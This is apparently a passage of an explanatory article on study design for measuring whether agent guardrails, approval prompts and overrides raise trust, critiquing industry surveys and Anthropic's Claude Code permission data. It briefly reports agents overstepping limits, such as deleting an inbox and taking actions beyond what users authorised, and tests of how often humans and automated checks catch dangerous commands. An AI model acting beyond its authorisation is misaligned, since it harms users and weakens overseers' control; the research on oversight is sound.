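Campbell and Stanley present surveying a single group before and after an event as a "bad example". In a 1940 classroom study they describe, students read Nazi propaganda. France fell during the study, which probably changed the students' attitudes more than the reading did. A news story about an agent deleting someone's inbox could distort a trust survey in the same way. Surveying a comparison group that doesn't use the agent on the same days would help separate the effect of the news from the effect of using the agent.

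In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. The students rated their trust near the start of an 80-minute lecture, at its end and again after a 10-day project. Average trust rose after the lecture and after the project. But during the lecture the instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot's features, set a short task and used Copilot to redo an earlier project. Because there was no comparison class, we can't tell which of these raised trust, or whether an hour alone with Copilot would have raised it as much.

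Familiarity is one likely cause, since about half of these students had never used Copilot. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote an essay with help from the language model GPT-4.1 and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 after each exchange. The researchers did nothing to increase trust, yet it rose by an average of 0.14 points per exchange. By the end, trust had risen by at least two points for 47 people and fallen by that much for only three. A comparison group that uses the same agent for the same length of time would control for this effect.

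Novelty can temporarily raise trust or use. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a small study of an agent that helps people plan their day, cites earlier work in which engagement often dropped once a system was no longer new. A second survey an hour after the first can't detect that drop, so the follow-up has to come weeks later, and the comparison group has to take it too.

People may also give the answer they think the researchers want. An employee who has just watched a manager demonstrate a new safety screen can guess that the manager hopes it is reassuring. Anonymous answers and a survey run by someone outside the project both help. A comparison group helps only if its members feel the same pressure, so they should also see a new feature on the screen, such as a panel that counts the emails the agent has handled.

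Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually low or high scores to move back towards the average on a second measurement. Some people score low partly by chance, perhaps because they were in a bad mood, and they tend to score higher the next time. Suppose average trust is 4.0 and people's first and second scores correlate at 0.6. If a company invites only the staff who scored 2 to a demonstration, their expected second score is 4 + 0.6 × (2 − 4) = 2.8. Their trust appears to rise by 0.8 even if the demonstration does nothing. The company can avoid this by inviting people regardless of their scores, or by randomly splitting the sceptics into two groups and showing the demonstration to only one, so that both groups regress equally.

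Regression to the mean probably explains some of the trust increases in *Authorship Drift* too. People whose trust rose by two points or more had started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for those whose trust stayed stable. The scale's upper limit also contributed to this gap, because nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can gain two points.

Average trust can rise between the two surveys because people drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people start with an average trust of 4.0, and 20 of them, whose average is 2.5, give up on the agent before the second survey. The other 80 have an average of 4.375, so trust seems to have risen by almost 0.4. Losses of this size are common. In the Milan study of video questions, 87 people reached the study website but only 56 finished a session, and Chiatti and colleagues analysed those 56.

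Researchers should try to survey people who stop using the agent, compare the baseline scores of those who stay and those who leave, and report how many people each study group lost. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health*, a trial of an exercise app, is a good model for reporting these losses. It started with 30 students in each of four groups and reports that 28, 25, 25 and 29 of them completed the final assessment.

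Finally, using the agent may change how people interpret the survey questions. Someone who has only used chatbots may read "How far do you trust the agent?" as a question about how well it writes. After an hour with an agent that sends email, the same person may read it as a question about giving the agent access to their account. Describing the agent clearly before the first survey reduces this problem, and so does asking concrete questions, such as how many of the next 100 emails it sends will contain a serious mistake.

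A comparison group removes this shift only if it happens in both groups. People who see an approval screen may start to count it as part of "the agent", but people who never see the screen can't do this. This is another reason to ask how much people would trust the agent if nobody checked its work.

### A group that skips the first survey

Answering the first survey can also affect people. Campbell and Stanley give the example of a weight-control study in which the initial weigh-in might itself prompt people to lose weight. In *Authorship Drift*, 19.2% of participants said the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. Similarly, someone who has just estimated how many mistakes an agent will make may watch it more closely.

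If this changes both groups' answers by the same amount, the comparison between them is still fair. But the first survey may make people more alert to the control, and then the control will have a larger effect in the study than among ordinary users, who never fill in a survey. The Solomon four-group design, which Solomon proposed in 1949, can detect this:

| Group | First survey | Sees the control | Final survey |
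|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

The difference in final scores between groups 1 and 2 is the control's effect on people who took the first survey, and the difference between groups 3 and 4 is its effect on people who didn't. If the two differences are about equal, the first survey probably didn't change the control's effect.

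*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies with this design, mostly about health. The clearest case was a Norwegian trial in which secondary-school students trained to teach their peers about sex. Among students who had filled in an 80-item questionnaire beforehand, 70% of those with the training had used a condom the last time they had sex, compared with 51% of those without it. Among students who had not filled it in, the shares were 43% and 52%. A trial that gave everyone the questionnaire would therefore have found a benefit of 19 percentage points, even though the training showed no benefit among students who had not filled it in.

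However, that result came from a subgroup of 403 students, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after a year. Across the ten studies, McCambridge and colleagues found little evidence of this kind of interaction and concluded that there were too few good studies to be sure. The studies measured behaviour, usually months later. People who rate their trust twice in an hour can remember their first answer, so the risk may be greater in a trust survey.

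Campbell and Stanley think the full design is often not worth "the more than double effort". They usually prefer to drop the first survey and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. In a study of trust in an agent, the first survey is usually worth keeping because it reduces the number of people needed. A sensible compromise is to let a random subset of the two most important groups skip it. *Awareness, Understanding and HIV Stigma in Response to Undetectable = Untransmittable Messages* used a version of the design in an online experiment where people read one of two messages about HIV and only some answered questions beforehand. A trust study could copy that layout, with two versions of an agent in place of the messages.

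### Four versions of the same agent

Comparing an agent with a visible control to one with no control mixes two effects. People may trust the first agent more because they can see the control, or because the control stops mistakes from reaching them. Separating these effects requires four versions of the agent, or study arms.

A check could compare each email's recipient with the user's request. If they don't match, the check would hold the email and the agent would correct the address. A panel beside the inbox could display "Recipient check: on".

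| Arm | What the user sees | What happens to a misaddressed email |
|---|---|---|
| No control | An ordinary panel | It goes out |
| Working but hidden | An ordinary panel | The check corrects it |
| Working and visible | "Recipient check: on" | The check corrects it |
| Visible but does nothing | "Recipient check: on" | It goes out |

The difference between the visible and hidden working controls measures the effect of seeing a control that works. The difference between the hidden control and no control measures the effect of receiving fewer mistakes, since users in both arms see the same screen. The inactive check serves as the sham control that the forecasting experiments lacked. If it raises trust as much as the working check, the display reassures people regardless of what the check does.

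The design suits automatic guardrails better than overrides. People can't use a stop button they can't see, so someone or something else has to operate a "hidden" override. One solution is to pair participants. When a person with a visible stop button halts the agent at the seventh email, the software also halts it there for a partner who has no button. Both experience the same interruptions, but only the person with the button chooses when they happen.

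Another difficulty with an inactive stop button is that people will discover it doesn't work when they press it. Their trust will then reflect the button's failure rather than the sight of it, so researchers should record trust before and after the press and analyse the two separately.

### Deception and debriefing

The last arm requires researchers to mislead people. Studies already use milder deception. In the Milan study, 27 of the 56 participants believed they were judging an AI system's answers when they were reading the correct answers from the dataset. That mistake was unlikely to hurt anyone, but a person who believes in a fake recipient check may take more risks during the study and may later rely on a similar label in their own email program.

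The study should therefore use test accounts and invented messages, so that the failed check doesn't expose anyone's data, and an ethics committee should approve it beforehand. In the consent form, researchers can tell participants that some details will be withheld until the end. They could also disclose that some participants will see safety features that don't work. That would be more honest, but it would make people in every arm doubt what they see and would probably shrink the effect.

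Researchers should debrief people before they leave. They should say plainly that the check did nothing, show which emails went to the wrong address and explain why the study needed the false label. They should then let people withdraw their data, ask whether anyone had suspected the truth, and confirm that participants have understood the correction. They should also tell people in the hidden arm that a check was running.

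Telling people that the check was fake will change their answers in a follow-up survey weeks later, but leaving them with a false belief for a month would be hard to justify. It is better to end the inactive arm after the first session and follow up only the other three.

### Planting mistakes in the exposure

If the agent makes no mistakes while participants are using it, a working check and an inactive one behave identically. If mistakes are left to chance, an agent that gets 98% of emails right will complete 20 emails without a mistake for about two-thirds of participants (0.98²⁰ = 0.67), who would never see the control do anything.

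Researchers should instead plant mistakes at a known rate, for example in 3 of 20 emails, and put them in the same places for everyone. An agent that makes mistakes in 15% of emails is worse than many real ones, so participants' absolute level of trust won't apply to a real product. The difference in trust between the arms is more informative, though it may also depend on the error rate. Researchers also need a known rate to judge whether people trust the agent too much.

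The timing of the mistakes matters because trust can change quickly. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot during two construction tasks. Average trust was 65.3 after people read about the robot, 76.5 after it delivered some material successfully and 57.0 after it failed. An apology with a sad face brought trust back to 65.6. In the second task, trust rose to 74.2, fell to 54.1 and recovered to 61.8 after another apology. Compared with the initial 65.3, a survey would have shown a rise of 11.2 points if taken after the first success, but a fall of 8.3 if taken after the first failure. All arms should therefore have the same number of tasks between the last planted mistake and the final survey.

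The agent's message after a mistake should also be the same in every arm. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study with 38 participants, trust fell after a robot violated it. By the last measurement, trust had recovered to 7.89, close to its original level, among people who received an explanation from the robot, but only to 6.21 among those who did not (p = .026). If only the visible control came with an explanation of each mistake, researchers could mistake the effect of the explanations for an effect of visibility.

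The study of simulated agent logs found that a return to good behaviour may not be enough to restore trust. One of Oh and colleagues' participants said that after a wrong action an agent "has to consistently behave well for a long time". The logs covered only a week, which is too short to measure how long that would be.

Over longer periods, trust can grow even if the system doesn't improve. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people met a small humanoid robot over several sessions. The robot made errors at a constant rate, yet people reported more trust and smiled more as the sessions went on. They may have learned what to expect. The paper also discusses other research suggesting that people adapt more easily to one repeated failure than to varied, unpredictable ones. A study may therefore find more trust if its agent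 always forgets the attachment than if it forgets an attachment, picks the wrong Anna and misquotes a price.

The Milan study found signs of both effects. After adjustment for trust, the odds that people would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each further task, or about 3.3 times over seven tasks. Among people who were shown deliberately wrong answers, the odds were about a sixth as high (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.63 times), but those groups had only 13 people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a long demonstration without mistakes is likely to make people more willing to delegate, whether or not it includes a control.

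### A worked example

In this invented example, two groups use the same email agent with the same working recipient check, but only one group can see the check. Both groups rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 7.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check visible | 4.0 | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| Check hidden | 4.1 | 4.8 | +0.7 |

Trust rose by 1.2 points in the group that saw the check and by 0.7 in the group that didn't, so the estimated effect of seeing the check is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 points. The 0.7-point rise came from familiarity, the agent's good work and whatever else the groups had in common. A company that surveyed only the first group would wrongly attribute the whole 1.2 points to the check.

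Comparing only the final scores gives 0.4. The two estimates differ because the groups started 0.1 apart, which can easily happen by chance. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains why neither is ideal. The group that starts lower tends to rise more through regression to the mean, so here the difference in changes is slightly too high and the difference in final scores is slightly too low.

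The better method is analysis of covariance, which predicts each person's final score from their group and their baseline score. If each extra point at baseline goes with 0.6 extra points at the end, the adjusted effect is

(5.2 − 4.8) − 0.6 × (4.0 − 4.1) = 0.46.

According to *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, statisticians generally agree that this kind of adjusted analysis should take precedence over an unadjusted one.

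The estimate also needs a margin of error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each group has 112 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.77, so the check probably has some effect. With 20 people in each group, it runs from about −0.3 to 1.2, so the study could not have shown whether the check raises or lowers scores.

### How many people the study needs

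An effect of 0.46 points is about 0.3 standard deviations in this example. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of final scores needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

people per arm. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offers a version that is easy to remember: divide 16 by the square of the standardised effect, which gives 178. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

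Adjusting for baseline scores reduces the number of people needed because those scores account for some of the differences between people. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show that this adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and final scores. Comparing changes in scores instead multiplies it by 2 − 2r. If r is 0.6, adjustment reduces the number from 175 people per arm to about 112 (0.64 × 175).

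| Correlation between first and final scores | Final scores only | Changes | Adjusted for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 175 | 175 | 131 |
| 0.6 | 175 | 140 | 112 |
| 0.7 | 175 | 105 | 89 |

A correlation of 0.6 may be a little optimistic. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials in which patients rated their own health. The average was 0.50, and most were between 0.4 and 0.6. Trust scores an hour apart might correlate more strongly, but mistakes by the agent could weaken the correlation if some people mind them much more than others do. A small pilot study would give a better estimate.

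Four arms of 112 come to 448 people. If 11% drop out, as in the exercise-app trial, the researchers must recruit 126 per arm, or 504 in total. Recruiting more people does not correct the bias if it is the sceptics who leave. These figures are for one main comparison, such as visible against hidden. Researchers who test four comparisons and divide the 5% threshold by four to limit false alarms need about 159 people per arm.

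The Solomon design needs far more people if its purpose is to detect an effect of the first survey. It takes about 349 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,400 in total, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the control's effect between people who took that survey and people who did not. Many studies that use the design, including *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*, first test for such a difference and combine the groups if they find none. In a small study, finding no difference is weak evidence that the first survey didn't change the control's effect.

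### Faults to look for in a published claim

Readers of a claim that some control "increased trust" can check for these faults:

- The two surveys asked different questions. The Virginia Tech study of OpenClaw, for example, asked about expectations and concerns beforehand and about overall perceptions and willingness to use the agent afterwards. Pochampally and colleagues' answers are useful, but nobody can subtract one set from the other.
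- There was no comparison group, or the comparison group used an older and less capable agent. In the second case, the better agent may explain the whole difference.
- The agent made no mistakes during the demonstration, or the final survey came straight after a success.
- The averages include everyone who answered the first survey but only those who stayed for the last.
- The report counts how many people "trust the agent more". With a single question on a 7-point scale, the researchers behind *Authorship Drift* calculated that a change of less than about two points in one person's trust could be measurement error. A headline that 60% of users gained trust may consist mostly of one-point changes.
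- The claim gives the rise as a percentage. Going from 4.0 to 5.2 looks like a 30% increase on a scale from 1 to 7, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would go from 3.0 to 4.2, a 40% increase.
- The researchers tested each group's rise separately. Campbell and Stanley call this "a wrong statistic in common use".

The last fault is easy to miss because every number in the report can be correct. Suppose the worked example had only 15 people in each group. The rise of 1.2 with the visible check would be statistically significant (p = .004), while the rise of 0.7 with the hidden check would narrowly miss significance (p = .06). A report could conclude from these results that only the visible check increased trust, without testing whether the two rises differ. The difference between them is 0.5, which could easily be chance in groups this small (p = .32).

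## Checking survey answers against what companies and users do

Trials with comparison groups are expensive, so claims about people's willingness to deploy agents often rest on simpler evidence that doesn't involve random assignment. Some of this evidence comes from one-time surveys of managers or the public, and some comes from records of what users let an agent do.

### What companies say they allow

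Company surveys seem to disagree about whether firms let agents act. Gartner (2025) found that only 15% of IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that no firm in its survey fully allowed agents to act on their own. But VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents let some changes to live software go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In another survey, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act without routine review (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

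| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May and June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 full-time staff | 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | Gartner sells research and advice to companies that buy technology |
| PYMNTS, May 2026 | 60 technology executives at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion | All wholesalers, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up | PYMNTS publishes business news and research. Its sign-up form allows it to share readers' details with a sponsor, but the article names none |
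| VentureBeat, August 2026, in Plumb | 140 readers and panel members | Of those whose firms deploy autonomous agents, 32% allowed some unreviewed changes and 24% were building towards it | VentureBeat promotes its own research, and striking results attract readers |
| Vanson Bourne, November 2026, in Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, said it could act without routine review or approval | Vanson Bourne is a research firm. The article doesn't name a client but quotes the head of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services |

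Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey counted. Gartner asked about agents that need no oversight at all. VentureBeat counted any firm that lets a low-risk agent make certain changes once they pass automated tests, which are a guardrail. Vanson Bourne included predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed office procedures. A company could answer both surveys truthfully and be in VentureBeat's 56% but not Gartner's 15%. The trade site CIO Dive reports that 75% of respondents in the Gartner survey were piloting or deploying some form of agent.

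Companies also use the word "agent" loosely. In VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, 71% of enterprises said that a quarter or fewer of their deployed "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own. So when a manager reports that people review everything the company's agents do, those "agents" may be chatbots.

The PYMNTS result is the most relevant to guardrails, because restricting agents to look-up access is a permission limit. All the wholesalers set this limit, and they used AI in 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS asked about, more than the retailers or construction firms did. Perhaps the strict limit made them comfortable using AI widely, but they may just have had more use for research and document writing. The sample is also tiny. The percentages fit 20 firms per industry, in which case the 5% of retailers that let agents act with human approval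 is a single company. The article also sometimes describes what firms allow and sometimes what they "would" allow, so some answers may describe intentions.

### The fall from 75% to 56%

In July 2026, 75% of VentureBeat's respondents at firms with autonomous agents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

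The July and August surveys covered different firms, and respondents to both chose to take part. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), which summarises VentureBeat's findings. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at firms with autonomous agents. If the proportion was similar in July, and both groups had been random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 6 to 32 percentage points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the fall, but the calculation can't correct for who volunteered.

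Plumb considers one difference between the groups, which is that people with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. That can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more permissive than average in both months (88% and 61%), so having more of them should have raised the August figure. But the groups probably differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely change their tools that fast. The share naming human review as the reliability investment they expected to grow fastest hardly changed, from 31% to 30%. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that companies became more cautious.

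The surveys give better evidence that companies can permit something without fully trusting it. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the 157 enterprises in the June survey allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, but only one in twenty fully trusted the automated tests that would approve those changes. This may not be reckless if the changes are small and reversible. However, half of the firms said that an agent had passed their tests and then failed a customer.

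In July, firms that had already suffered such a failure were moving faster towards removing human review. Firms that deploy more agents have more chances to see one fail and more reason to automate approval, so this doesn't show that failures make companies bolder.

### Wanting better controls and having them

In the November survey, 87% of decision-makers said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. A manager could agree because approval is too lax or because it is too slow. Both complaints seem common, since 87% also wanted faster authorisation, and 91% of those people wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Nobody appears to have asked whether better controls would lead them to deploy more AI.

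Some companies lack even basic overrides. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported that 21% of enterprises could not stop such spending in real time, although many wanted to set their own permissions rather than rely on a vendor's. In the November survey, 25% of those who had quickly deployed or expanded AI reported losing visibility into, control over or track of agents' permissions. These companies were willing to deploy without the controls they said they needed.

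A written policy can also understate how much a company delegates. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. It recommends examining how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject what the agent proposes. A company that answers "yes, a human approves every payment" could check these records to see whether people actually review the payments.

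### Why "would you trust it more if…" invites a yes

Members of the public strongly support controls when asked about them directly. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked people whether they "would be more willing to trust an AI system" if it had each of eight safeguards. For the safeguard of letting people correct, override or challenge the system's output, 84% agreed. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. It concerned AI in general, not agents.

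KPMG sells auditing and advice, so it gains if companies believe that safeguards win customers. However, the university's team led the design, data collection and analysis, according to the study's US summary, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The safeguard closest to KPMG's business, independent third-party assurance, was also the least popular, at 74%.

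The other seven safeguards all scored between 82% and 86%. Training an organisation's employees scored as high as a human override. Such similar scores suggest that many people were expressing general approval of safety rather than weighing each safeguard separately.

The question makes it easy to agree. It doesn't mention delays, extra prompts or a higher price, so people can imagine an override that has no drawbacks and always works. To disagree, they have to say that being able to correct a machine would make no difference to them. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, and the survey counted even "somewhat agree" as a yes.

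People can also say they are "more willing" when the change is too small to affect what they do. In the same study, 46% of people were already willing to trust AI and 84% agreed about the override, so at least 30% (46 + 84 − 100) were in both groups. An override might give these people more confidence, but it couldn't make them willing to trust AI, because they already were.

Changes in the survey answers over time are another reason to doubt them. In 17 countries, the share of people who said safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024, while trust in AI fell. The university and KPMG link the increase to greater concern about risks. If they are right, the answers partly reflect how worried people are.

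Unprompted answers look very different from prompted ones. Only 8.8% of usable comments in the survey of 289 US adults asked for a final say, though the question didn't mention approval. A fairer test would describe the same agent to two randomly chosen groups, mention the override to only one, and ask both how many of ten emails they would let it send. Schaap and colleagues varied control in a similar way for imagined investments, and a final say moved the average preference by half a point on a seven-point scale.

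### Stated trust and reported use

The consulting firm EY argues that people use AI despite not trusting it. Its report *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) draws on a survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets. Only 48% trusted organisations to follow their own AI principles, and about seven in ten considered human oversight essential. Yet in the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. For example, 11% had let it manage their finances and carry out banking tasks.

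These percentages don't show that anyone acted against their beliefs, because the 16% who used such AI could all be among the 48% who trusted organisations. To show that, EY would need to report how much the users themselves trusted the AI. The trust question was also about organisations, and someone may distrust a bank's principles but find its software reliable.

The usage figures are also self-reported. Nine per cent said they had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi, but some may have been counting ordinary cars with driver assistance.

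EY also reports that people in "Pioneer Markets", where 24% have used autonomous AI, feel more comfortable with AI. EY chose those markets partly because people there felt positive about AI, which largely explains the finding. EY sells assurance and consulting, and its report advises companies to make safeguards visible. It found that 67% of people would trust AI more if an independent group reviewed it, but this is another question people tend to say yes to.

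### What Claude Code users permit

Usage records don't depend on people remembering or describing their behavior accurately. Anthropic published the most detailed ones, which come from Claude Code, its coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn the prompts off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45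 seconds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. This figure covers users of all experience levels and measures how sessions start, so comparing it with the earlier 20% and 40% can't show whether people had become more or less permissive.

Other users kept the prompts but made exceptions. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed more than they appeared to. A rule that allows Python, for instance, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had rules allowing every command and another 43% had rules that in effect allowed almost every command, but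 it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost half had effectively turned off the prompts; otherwise, about a quarter had. Some of them may have believed that the prompts still protected them.

Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these records. It sells Claude Code, and it published the mid-2026 figures to support replacing approval prompts with its own automated check. The February report also argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

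### Trust, impatience and who stays

Anthropic's February report suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent, and records from the company's own staff fit this reading. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may well have supervised less because the agent needed less supervision. But nobody measured their trust, and Anthropic used Claude to judge whether the tasks had succeeded.

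The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced customers hadn't stopped paying attention. Anthropic attributes it to a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. A rough calculation, assuming that sessions contain similar numbers of turns and that interruption rates depend only on whether approvals are turned off, shows how large the effect would have to be. Going from 20% to 40% of sessions without approvals would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if people interrupted 21% of turns without approvals and 1% with them. The gap could be that wide, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

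Interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Counting interruptions also misses the corrections users make after the agent has finished. In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of coding agents, Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Pushing back after a turn can't prevent what the agent did during it, however.

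Impatience could produce the same rise in auto-approval without any increase in trust. Users can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, and 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Anthropic reports that prompt fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, one of its customers, to bypass the checks entirely. Users also approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they were still willing to refuse the agent when they thought a decision deserved attention.

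The rise could occur even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always turn approvals off and 80 never do. If 8 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, 40% of the remaining users work without approvals, twice the original share. Some selection of this kind is very likely, because the February figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions before the report came out, they had to start about five a day, including weekends and holidays, which typical programmers are unlikely to do.

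Anthropic also measured the agent's longest turns, the top one in a thousand. These grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users may partly explain the drop.

These records support selection and impatience more directly than growing trust, though all three probably contribute. Anthropic could measure selection by checking how often the 750-session users turned approvals off in their first 50 sessions. If they already did so 40% of the time, experience changed little. If they began at 20%, they did change, and Anthropic could use a short survey to find out whether they had come to trust the agent or were tired of the prompts.

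### The missing comparison group

Even with that analysis, the records couldn't show whether a visible control makes people more willing to use an agent. Everyone in them had approval prompts and could interrupt the agent, so there is no comparison group without these controls. The records also exclude people who refused to try Claude Code.

Users who turn approval prompts off may still have needed them at first. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, forecasters who had been free to adjust a model were later more likely to accept one unadjusted. Approval prompts might similarly make nervous beginners willing to start using an agent, though the same people might have started without them.

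From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check that blocks risky actions the default for new sessions on several plans, replacing approval prompts. This change doesn't settle whether guardrails make people willing to deploy agents, because comparing use before and after would mix the effect of the check with the effects of fewer interruptions, new models and new customers. Comparing people who chose the check with people who didn't has the same weakness as comparing new and experienced users. For example, Anthropic reports that business customers using the check submitted about 25% more code changes, but the most active programmers may have been the first to adopt it.

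A company could get a clearer answer by running the same automated check for all new accounts but showing it to only a randomly chosen half. It could then compare how many tasks each group hands over and, a month later, how many people start a session with permission checks bypassed. Detecting a rise from 25% to 28% would take about 3,400 accounts in each group. Anthropic analysed 500,000 sessions for one part of its February report.

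## Testing whether the override works when it is needed

A trial like that could show that a visible check leads people to hand over more work, but not how many mistakes the check stops. To measure the share it catches, researchers can again plant mistakes, so that they know when the agent is doing something wrong.

### Planting a harmless mistake

A company can test the approval screen of its email agent by replacing one ordinary request with a request to send a contract to the wrong customer, then recording who approves it. The software holds the email back whatever the user decides. If 100 people each see one such request and 14 refuse it, the catch rate is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 22%. The company should also count how many ordinary emails people refuse, because someone who refuses everything catches every mistake but gets no use out of the agent.

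A test of the override should plant mistakes only rarely, because people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%. Approving or rejecting an agent's requests is a different task, but a test in which half the requests are bad probably overstates the share of bad requests that people catch in ordinary use.

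Frequent tests can also change the performance they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added trials with feedback. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the added trials helped more with the kind they included more often. Airports in many countries use a similar method, in which software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags to monitor and train staff. A company that plants a misaddressed email every week may therefore make its staff better at catching misaddressed emails but no better at noticing a wrong payment.

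The company should place some of the mistakes at random moments late in long sessions. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, the company would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

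Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The table shows how often the two agreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. The comparison is fair if the software chose at random when the command appeared, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

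Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its own product. It did not list the commands or report how many safe prompts the testers refused. The testers worked in a test environment, where approving a destructive command could not harm their own projects. Programmers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and a real mistake is often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. The true rate for programmers at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

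The 89% also depends on the choice of commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate.

### Why other tests found higher catch rates

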